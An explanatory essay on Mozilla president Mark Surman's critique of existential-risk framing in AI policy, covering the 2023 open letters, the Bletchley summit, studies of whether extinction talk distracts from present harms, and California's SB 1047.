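# Mark Surman's critique of existential-risk framing in AI safety debates

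## Mark Surman, Mozilla and the AI risk debate since 2023

Mark Surman is the president of Mozilla, the nonprofit group behind the Firefox web browser. Since 2023 he has criticised the role of existential risk in AI policy debates. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Surman does not deny long-term risk, and he wants governments to regulate AI. His own writing is milder than the usual summary of his critique, which is that fear of a speculative catastrophe draws attention from the harms AI already does and gives a few large companies an excuse to keep the technology to themselves. He made the parts of this argument at different times, and some much more firmly than others.

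### A nonprofit that owns companies

Mozilla began as a group of programmers who wanted an alternative to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Surman recalls in McKinsey's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman* that after about five years the group created a foundation to serve as a public asset, plus a subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, to make Firefox and compete in the market. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*, he explains that foundations that own companies are unusual in North America but common in Europe, citing Lego, Ikea and Bosch. He joined in 2008, spent more than a decade building up the philanthropic arm, and now oversees the whole portfolio.

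Google is Mozilla's "biggest source of revenue", Surman said in Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age* (2025), "but we're also one of their biggest critics." Mozilla therefore depends on one of the few large technology companies whose power he warns about. He also has an interest in the other direction, because Mozilla builds and funds open-source AI and gains if open models do well.

The Mozilla Foundation turned to AI before ChatGPT was released. Surman said in Tech Brew's *Mozilla Foundation president on regulating Big Tech and AI* that he and his board concluded around 2018 that the foundation's traditional focus on the web and privacy would no longer give it the influence it wanted. It published a white paper on "trustworthy AI" in December 2020, according to the foundation's *Mark Surman* page. By August 2023, he told Tech Brew, the foundation had for four or five years devoted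 all of its $30 million in spending on policy, advocacy, fellowships and grants to that subject.

In an interview with the Semafor journalist Louise Matsakis, Surman defined "trustworthy" in terms of agency and accountability (Matsakis (2023), in *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*). Agency means that people can steer the system. For example, a YouTube viewer can tell the recommendation engine to show less violence, and it does. Accountability means that whoever deploys a system answers for the harm it causes, whether a biased loan decision or a wider effect such as a flood of misinformation before an election. Both are standards for products that people already use, and his definition does not mention systems that their own developers cannot control.

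Mozilla funded the idea in two further ways. Mozilla Ventures, a $35 million fund, invests in young companies that share its values. One of them, Lelapa AI in South Africa, works on conversational AI in African languages. On 22 March 2023, Surman and the computer scientist Moez Draief also announced Mozilla.ai, a startup that would build open-source tools, beginning with a "trust layer" on top of large language models. In their launch essay, *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) worried about bias, machines that produce convincing lies, and technology giants using the new wave of AI to tighten their hold on cloud computing, but they did not mention extinction. The giants had supplied the computing power and much of the funding for most of the new models.

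### Harms, risks and kinds of openness

Catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. It covers very large-scale harm from AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of control, whether or not humanity survives. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, privacy violations and disinformation.

The other set of terms describes who has access to a model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model does. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service and never see its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their frontier products this way, as AI News noted in its report on a 2026 letter, signed by Mozilla, in favour of open weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

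Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The developer must release weights, code and enough information about the training data for others to study, change and rebuild the system, which few developers do. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in February 2025, Surman compared Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek, both open-weight, to a street hot dog, saying "you just don't know what's in it". His example of fully open-source AI is the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. On episode 136 of the Moonshots Podcast (2024), he also criticised Meta's licence for Llama, which stops being free for a company that reaches 700 million users. Open-source licences have no such caps.

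In practice, people blur the distinction between open-source and open-weight models, and Surman did too in 2023. When the US government asked about models with "widely accessible weights", he and Camille François of Columbia University described them in *A Third Way on AI* as "in essence, open-source foundation models". So when he defends "open source" against its critics, he is usually defending open-weight release as well.

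### The two open letters of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Its concerns were broader than its reputation as a doomsday letter suggests. The signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but in the same paragraph they also asked about propaganda and the loss of jobs. They wanted auditing, watermarks and liability for harm, all of which fit Mozilla's idea of accountability. They also wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a position Surman could have endorsed.

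The second document included none of this. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The organisers did write in the press release that addressing the harms people already felt was crucial, and their director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. But the statement people signed was about extinction.

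The day it appeared, a columnist at Fortune (2023) wrote that it repeated one of the most heavily criticised features of the pause letter by drawing attention to possible long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. The distraction argument was thus in general circulation before Surman had much to do with it. He appears to have made no public comment on either document. One news report on the pause letter, ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, includes him, but he talks there about Mozilla.ai and the careless release of generative AI.

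Surman came closest to stating a view that spring in a Semafor interview published on 26 May, four days before the extinction statement. When Matsakis asked what worried him, he said his worries were "kind of boring". He worried that companies would keep moving fast and breaking things, and would roll products out to billions of people without thinking about side effects, as social media companies had. He said the big thing to worry about was the imbalance between people's interests and those of the platforms, "much more than the fear of god-like AI". He granted that the systems would be powerful, but his "immediate concern" was that too few companies controlled them.

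Surman's claim to Semafor was fairly modest. He was more worried about concentrated power than about god-like AI, but he did not say that god-like AI was impossible, that people who feared it were crowding out other work, or that companies were exploiting the fear. He treated concentrated power as a separate harm that was already under way and had causes unrelated to fear of extinction. He did not argue until the autumn that this fear was making the concentration of power worse.

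### The week of Bletchley Park

On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI. As Surman and François describe it, the order called on the Federal Trade Commission to promote competition and told the Department of Commerce to collect views on both the risks and the benefits of models with widely accessible weights, among other things. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society.

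The summit was designed to focus on extreme risks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that people should not lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be so serious that the summit should concentrate on such outcomes, Computer Weekly reported. The first day's sessions covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. But 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a broader text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It lists fairness, bias, privacy and accountability among issues it calls "critically important", then turns to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The practical results leaned towards frontier models. Governments and ten companies backed joint testing of the next generation of models, and Britain launched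 an AI Safety Institute to do some of it, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Mozilla Foundation. But two days before the summit opened, Mozilla joined more than 100 organisations in a letter of protest to Sunak. They called the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules, according to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Their examples of what it should have covered were a worker fired by an algorithm, a borrower profiled by postcode, and predictive policing. The foundation also supported an alternative as one of ten funders of a $200 million programme for rights-protecting and worker-focused AI, which Vice President Harris announced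 in London that week, Partnership on AI noted.

Surman's own contribution was Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, where his name stands second, after François's. The signatories asked for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, with three aims:

- to speed up understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research;
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability, partly by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large systems;
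- to lower the barriers for new companies that want to build responsible AI.

In the statement's central sentence, the signatories rejected the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" of foundational models can protect society from large-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The word "only" makes this a narrow claim. Hardly anyone would argue that closed control is the sole route to safety, and a person could sign the statement while believing that a few exceptionally dangerous models should stay closed. The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but replied that the same is true of proprietary technology. They did not address whether it is true to the same degree.

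The loose wording probably explains why such a wide range of people signed. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Deborah Raji, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, all signed. Yann LeCun of Meta, three people from the French developer Mistral and an employee of the investment firm a16z signed too, and for them open models were also a business matter. The list reached 1,821 names. The signatories admitted to "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", the policy question that the summit had raised.

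### "A Third Way on AI"

On 7 November, the week after the summit, Surman and François published the essay that contains most of his critique. They wrote that much of the talk around the executive order and the summit had offered a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear". They wanted a third position that "examines the real risks and benefits of AI", and said that foundations, researchers and activists had held it for years while headlines "often looked past them". That remark is the closest the essay comes to a distraction claim, but it is a complaint about coverage, and Surman and François give no figures for it.

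They then set out three levers for responsible governance. The first is regulation that protects people and holds companies to account. Here they praised the executive order for dealing with present risks while also exploring "longer-term, more speculative risks", so they did not want governments to ignore the long term. They liked the summit less because they saw in it too much self-regulation by companies and nods towards licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to train or release certain models. They adopted the view of Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the testing agreement contains a licensing scheme, though, so they were objecting to an idea under discussion rather than to anything the countries had adopted.

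The second lever is open markets. The essay notes that Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and that Google bought DeepMind years earlier. It calls for regulators to enforce competition law before the pattern of social media repeats. The third lever is open source, which gives small companies the components they need and lets outsiders look for bias and security flaws.

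Their sharpest criticism comes under this last heading, where they wrote that some people, whom they did not name, "use the fear of existential risk" to argue for measures that would end open-source AI. They warned that rushing into such measures "in response to speculative fears" could waste the technology's potential for no good reason. They preferred "responsible release" and were pleased that the Department of Commerce would gather evidence first. They also acknowledged that open source is not a panacea and that companies can twist it to consolidate power further.

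Surman held the same position a year later. When the host of the Moonshots Podcast asked him in November 2024 how to avoid disastrous outcomes on the way to superhuman AI, he answered that lawmakers should regulate against risks, not "amorphous fears", and that they urgently needed an evidence-based way to tell which risks were real. He agreed that safety was government's job, but he thought it dangerous for a handful of vendors to end up "cornering the market on safety".

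### From Bletchley to Paris

Surman criticized the Bletchley summit most harshly fifteen months later, during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He told The Innovator that open source "was wrongly and cynically painted as the bad guy" at Bletchley, and that opinion had since shifted in its favor.

The record partly supports Surman. The UK government's programme listed open source under risks from unpredictable advances, and one discussion group raised the concern that open-sourcing AI could be a major risk, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. A press item from that week, which OpenUK (2023) preserved, describes two camps, with OpenAI, Anthropic and people worried about existential risk on the closed side and Meta, Stability AI and EleutherAI on the open side. But the declaration does not mention open source, and Meta and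 Mistral, which both release open-weight models, took part in the testing agreement. Surman's word "cynically" is a separate charge about motive, and in the interview he named no one and offered no evidence for it.

Fortune (2025) observed that Bletchley and the follow-up meeting in Seoul had concentrated on existential risk. Discussion in Paris centred on investment, public infrastructure and openness. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, both supported open-source AI. Backers launched Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI that began with $400 million, and ROOST, a nonprofit for open safety tools that Mozilla had helped to seed. These examples come from Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, by its chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, who sat on the summit's steering committee and so was assessing an event she had helped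 to plan. Surman called Paris "an important turning point". The political mood did change, but leaders' support for open-source AI does not show that open release is safe.

These criticisms mix three claims. The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. Surman only touched on it in 2023, but the protest letter that Mozilla signed made it directly. The concentration claim, which Surman has emphasized most, is that fear of catastrophe supports rules that leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. The third claim is that the feared risks are speculative, which might mean that they are unlikely, or only that nobody has good evidence about them yet. Surman and François did not say which they meant. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a real danger could still give a company a convenient argument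 for limiting competition.

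## Does attention to extinction risk crowd out present harms?

Surman made the distraction claim more directly in February 2024, three months after "A Third Way on AI", as first author of a Mozilla white paper written with Bdeir and colleagues. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* said that the story of a battle between optimists and "doomers" had "sucked attention away from more pragmatic and thoughtful approaches to AI". The paper blamed both camps. The optimists thought that nothing should restrict AI, and the doomers wanted constraints that, in Mozilla's view, could limit today's benefits and make existing risks worse. Mozilla counted itself among the "AI realists", who were cautiously optimistic and had been working on present harms with little media attention.

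The harms they had in mind included bias and discrimination, job loss, deception and harassment on social media, the extraction of sensitive information from people's online activity, and election disinformation. Surman's priorities for legislators were slightly different. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that privacy, competition and consumer protection should come first and would together form the basis for governing AI. He thought laws connecting AI to civil rights might take decades because nobody quite knew how to write them. So even in his own plan, much of the law on discrimination comes later, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

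In the white paper, Surman and colleagues said that openness and transparency would help to mitigate "both everyday and catastrophic risks". They called heightened awareness of AI risk a good thing and credited people with "more extreme perspectives" with raising it among consumers. Surman also told MIT Sloan Management Review that policy had gone better than Mozilla predicted in 2020. All this fits poorly with the idea that fear of extinction had sidetracked everyone. But in the white paper's chapter on regulation, Surman and colleagues accused makers of proprietary models of presenting "hypothetical catastrophic threats" to lawmakers as the most important issue, "neglecting existing AI harms like bias and discrimination".

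Other critics had put it more bluntly. In 2023, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers. *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" in an editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* answers.

### Three versions of the claim

These complaints run together three claims that need different evidence.

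| Version | What it says | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Talk of extinction lowers public concern about present harms, or news coverage of them | People who read about extinction come to care less about bias or job loss | Concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
| Agenda | Governments and funders give extinction the time and money they would have given present harms | A regulator drops work on bias to staff a unit for frontier models, or a foundation moves its grants | Work on present harms carries on as it would have anyway |
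| Remedies | Policies aimed at extinction do little for present harms, or make them worse | Rules reach only the largest models and miss welfare or lending software | The same rule reduces both kinds of risk |

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms into steps, one of which is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and money, and faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. Evidence against the distraction argument calls for the same caution, since ChatGPT may also explain any growth in AI ethics grants after 2023.

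### Public concern and news coverage

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who reads what. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, with 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes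 were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase was no longer significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

One result, from the second experiment, does suggest some crowding out. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after adjustment the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment instead found a rise of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from its p-value suggests that any fall would be about 0.2 points at most. Participants in the third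 experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the attention version as a claim about individuals, but it has limits. Five headlines in one sitting are a weak substitute for months of coverage, and a person filling in rating scales can score every danger highly, whereas a minister planning a two-day summit has to leave things out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise takes the result to weigh against distraction at the individual level, but treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

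Extinction does not dominate news coverage either. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of them. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination in 32.9 per cent. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones, but in only 9.1 per cent of articles.

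The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, and an average over nearly three years could hide a surge in the spring of 2023. The choice of categories also matters. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in a fifth of American articles, but that category includes both ordinary malfunctions and extinction. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction.

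These studies don't quite test the complaint from Surman and his co-authors, who said that the fight between optimists and doomers drew attention from pragmatic *approaches*, which in practice means from people like themselves. A newspaper can report on job losses every week without quoting an AI realist, and the studies did not count who was quoted.

### What governments and funders did

The Bletchley summit best supports the claim that extinction risk crowds present harms off the agenda, since every session on loss of control used time that could have gone to predictive policing. The hosts argued that existing national and international processes could better address bias and misinformation. That same week, Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement.

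Extinction hardly comes up further from the summits. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reports of all 18 American state AI committees that had published one. Nearly all the reports dated from 2023 or later. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 per cent of them and misinformation in 44 per cent. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, a risk that appears in 48 per cent of the research literature used for comparison. Only 13 per cent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the literature.

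Migineishvili and colleagues also scored how thoroughly each committee discussed benefits and risks. For government services, discussion of benefits scored 83 per cent of the maximum and discussion of risks 58 per cent. If anything crowded out present harms in these reports, it was more likely the promise of efficiency and growth than fear of extinction.

State laws show a similar pattern. Of 144 new AI laws in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted another 109 enacted by 1 July 2026, 14 of which regulated companion chatbots. Only California and New York had laws requiring safety frameworks for frontier models, and Illinois was close to adding a third.

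But Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against one present harm, algorithmic discrimination. The main case is Colorado, where legislators greatly narrowed a law they had passed in 2024. He does not link this to fear of extinction. The outside pressure he describes came from the Trump administration, which threatened to challenge burdensome state AI laws and also opposed state rules for frontier models. General resistance to regulation can hurt efforts to address both present harms and extinction risk.

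Funding for work on present harms grew after the extinction statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. Harris announced the $200 million programme that November. In 2025 ten foundations, including Mozilla's, promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The money is for work on democracy, labour, security, education and culture, so only part of it will go to present harms in the strict sense. These sums make it hard to argue that funding disappeared, but they don't show what the foundations would have given without the extinction debate.

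### Shared causes and competing remedies

Brauner and Chan (2023) gave the fullest reply to the distraction claim in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* six months before Mozilla's white paper. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have the same root causes, so setting one against the other makes both harder to address. Both researchers had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures. They were answering a common complaint and did not mention Surman.

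One such cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended. An American health system wanted an algorithm to allocate care according to need, and the designers measured need by past spending. Because the country had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is competitive and economic pressure combined with weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority adopted AI-generated risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to lead organisations to keep giving more control to more capable systems.

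They thought this could happen within two decades, a normal planning period in climate policy. Governments there deal with air pollution and current disasters while also trying to prevent worse weather later, and they wanted AI policy to work the same way. They proposed four remedies:

- public oversight of computing power and data, including government monitoring of very large uses of computing power;
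- independent audits of AI laboratories, backed by a standards body, national enforcement and an international organisation;
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no very-high-risk uses such as lethal autonomous weapons;
- less spending on making AI smarter and more on safety, transparency and social impact, with much more public money for groups outside the industry.

The shared causes in this argument are very general, which weakens it. The health system could have fixed its algorithm by choosing a better measure of need and checking the results by race, without any progress on controlling systems smarter than people. Completely solving that control problem would not have stopped Dutch officials from trusting a bad risk score. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Whether they compete has to be judged separately for each remedy.

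Audits come closest to addressing both extinction risk and present harms. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026, endorsed by OpenAI, that would require yearly third-party audits of frontier models starting in 2028. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists California legislation that would require independent child-safety audits of companion-chatbot operators, with reports to the attorney general. Both schemes need a profession of independent auditors and a legal right to look inside companies, and building these for one purpose helps the other. But the tests hardly overlap, since checking how a chatbot talks to a child about self-harm reveals nothing about whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control.

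Legal liability works better for present harms than for catastrophic ones because it requires an identifiable victim who can sue a company that can afford to pay. A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and no one could sue after an extinction. People who worry about the worst outcomes therefore want rules that apply before release, but those rules may not address present harms. For example, monitoring computing power catches the few largest training runs but would probably have missed the software behind the Dutch scandal, which didn't require a frontier model.

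A legislature can address both present harms and extinction risk. Babwah Brennen reports that in 2026 Connecticut restricted AI-driven pricing and protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. The two goals conflict most over limits on releasing model weights, because Mozilla regards openness as a remedy for both kinds of risk.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has since made a more careful version of this argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and that work on these risks and work on present harms could in theory inform each other. They object to a way of ranking problems that they associate with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. On this reasoning, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied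 by a nearly unlimited number of future people, outweighs any harm to people alive now, so extinction always comes first, however much the remedies for the two overlap. They add that neglecting present harms could itself end in catastrophe, since rights violations can erode democracy, and eroded democracies may be unable to coordinate against existential threats.

Loi and colleagues also point to money and access. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. One of its technology fellows worked for a senator who later helped lead the Senate's AI policy forums. These facts show that safety research has rich and well-connected backers, but not that the backers would otherwise have paid for work on bias. The paper also gives no total for funding of bias work to compare with the $336 million.

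The point about ranking is stronger, but it applies only to people who rank risks by counting trillions of future lives. It doesn't apply to Brauner and Chan, who wrote about a danger that might arrive within twenty years, when most people now living would still be alive. If that danger is probable enough to take seriously, it justifies concern without counting future lives.

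## Does fear of catastrophe favour a few closed companies?

Surman made his most careful argument about the concentration of power among a few companies in *AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to the US Senate. It is dated 8 November 2023, the day after "A Third Way on AI" came out. A group of senators had invited him to a forum on privacy and liability. He wrote that a restrictive licensing regime would make a few dominant companies the "gatekeepers" of AI and disadvantage small firms, startups and open-source developers.

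Surman wrote that binding rules should apply to open developers too, and warned that many actors use openness "as a facade". He also distrusted regulating only the companies that deploy AI. His example was a mental health company that adapts a big laboratory's model into a chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. The laboratory can best fix faults that come from the original training, such as bias, but other faults come from how the company uses the model. He wanted liability to depend on where the fault came from, and to treat a small nonprofit research group differently from a large company that releases open models as part of its business strategy.

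The argument behind the word "gatekeepers" has three premises:

1. People use fear of catastrophe to argue for licensing, or for limits on open release.
2. Such rules favour the companies that already lead.
3. Concentrated control of AI is itself a serious harm, and may make AI more dangerous.

### The call for licences

The first premise, that AI companies asked for licensing, is easy to document. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said something similar, according to Brookings. Surman's statement links to Altman's testimony. But the youth group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, publisher of the pause letter, also lobbied congressional leaders for licensing, in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Neither sells AI, and they based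 their case on present harms as well as future threats.

On the day the extinction statement appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research and teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who use it to gather wealth and power. In their view, the industry leaders who signed the statement were the people best placed to do that, and the rules those leaders had proposed "would further cement their power". They added that the leaders should shut down their data centres at once if they really thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

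That last point is weaker than it sounds, since an executive can believe that the danger is some years off, or that a rival would carry on regardless. Most signatories, as Brauner and Chan pointed out, were academics with no market position to protect. Surman's version avoids the problem because it concerns the effect of a rule and does not depend on anyone's sincerity. A licensing scheme proposed in good faith could still shut out small developers.

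For how that would happen, he relied on Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to develop the most advanced AI, and that this would worsen five risks:

- A security flaw in one model would affect thousands of applications built on it.
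- A job applicant could face the same rejection everywhere, because every employer used the same screening tool.
- A few companies would decide what counts as acceptable speech.
- Chatbots with the same opinions could shift public attitudes on a huge scale.
- Licensed companies would gain political power and could dismiss their critics as uninformed.

Open weights don't automatically solve the first two problems, since a thousand applications built on one free model share its flaws as well.

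Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that governments could not enforce licensing, because malicious developers would ignore it and training costs were falling fast. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train. A licence required only above some level of computing power would work for a few years at most.

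The objections that a rule is unenforceable and that it is a serious barrier to competition fit together only if law-abiding developers follow the rule and others ignore it. A startup would then give up while a criminal group trained its model anyway. Someone who expects dangerous systems soon might still think the rule well worthwhile if it delayed them by a few years.

### Three developers under SB 1047

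California came close to testing the second premise with State Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill focused on catastrophe. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", mainly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or AI acting with little human supervision.

It did not require licences, though. In a letter supporting it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) stressed that companies would assess their own risks and would not need a government agency's permission to train or deploy a model. The state attorney general could sue them if they broke the rules.

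Until 2027 the bill covered a new model only if its training both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Three invented developers illustrate these rules, assuming that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, which is the ratio between the two main thresholds.

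| Developer | Operations | Computing cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab training its own model | 5 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | No |
| Firm fine-tuning a covered open-weight model | 8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | No |
| Large lab training a frontier model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $150 million | Yes |

The university lab would stay exempt even if computing became a hundred times cheaper. Its $5 million would then buy 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the first threshold, but its spending would still be $95 million below the second. The fine-tuning firm would have no duties as a developer either.

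The large lab would have to secure its model against theft, be able to shut it down, publish a safety protocol, test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could cost it up to 10 per cent of its computing bill, or $15 million, and later ones up to 30 per cent, or $45 million. A company that can pay for the training run could probably afford the auditor too. On its face, then, the bill put its costs on the leading companies and spared their smaller competitors.

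The rules could still harm the fine-tuning firm indirectly. The large lab would have to consider what other people might do to its model after release, including removing its safeguards, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. That duty is harder for an open developer to meet because, once people have downloaded the weights, it can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer as a closed developer can. (The shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer still controlled.) If the lab responded by keeping its weights private, the fine-tuning firm would lose the model its business depended on, even though the firm itself had no obligations to the state.

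Meta argued that SB 1047 would make developers less likely to release open models, for fear of being blamed for every use of them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Supporters answered in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still open-source a covered model after testing it and reasonably judging the risk. But read literally, the bill's definition of a covered derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which left it unclear how far the original lab would be responsible for copies that cost less to fine-tune.

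### Surman's verdict and the veto

In an interview published on 25 August 2024, Surman said of the bill that "the intent is good", and he thought it raised many of the right questions about safety (Hendrix, 2024, *A Conversation with Mark Surman, President of Mozilla*). But he found its drafting "really speculative". The bill would make developers foresee what others might do with a model and take responsibility for the results. He feared that this could harm open-source projects, where the developer may be only a loose community or a handful of researchers. However, few small groups of researchers spend $100 million on a training run. Surman knew that legislators had just added a $10 million limit for fine-tuning, but said that Mozilla had not yet studied the changes properly.

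Earlier that month, Mozilla had put its objections in writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which develop and host open models (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024)). They compared the bill to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. This is a poor comparison, because a ransom note is far less serious than a critical harm, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere. They made a better point when they complained that the bill was vague and asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance". The later text replaced this with a requirement that developers take "reasonable care".

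They also expected startups and universities to pass the computing threshold before long. At the end of August, Mozilla said in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies. Mozilla objected that a new state board would oversee the threshold without being legally required to update it as AI proved safe. The bill did require yearly updates, made with advice from the open-source community and aimed at models that posed significant risk, though it did not explicitly require the threshold to rise if models proved safe. But the $100 million floor would have stayed in place, adjusted only for inflation, so the state could not have used the computing threshold to cover cheap new models.

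Most of the large companies opposed the bill too. Meta and Google wrote to legislators against it, as did more than 130 startup founders. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that federal agencies should handle risks to national security. Anthropic (2024) gave it lukewarm support, saying that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that the burden would fall on large labs like itself. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also backed it.

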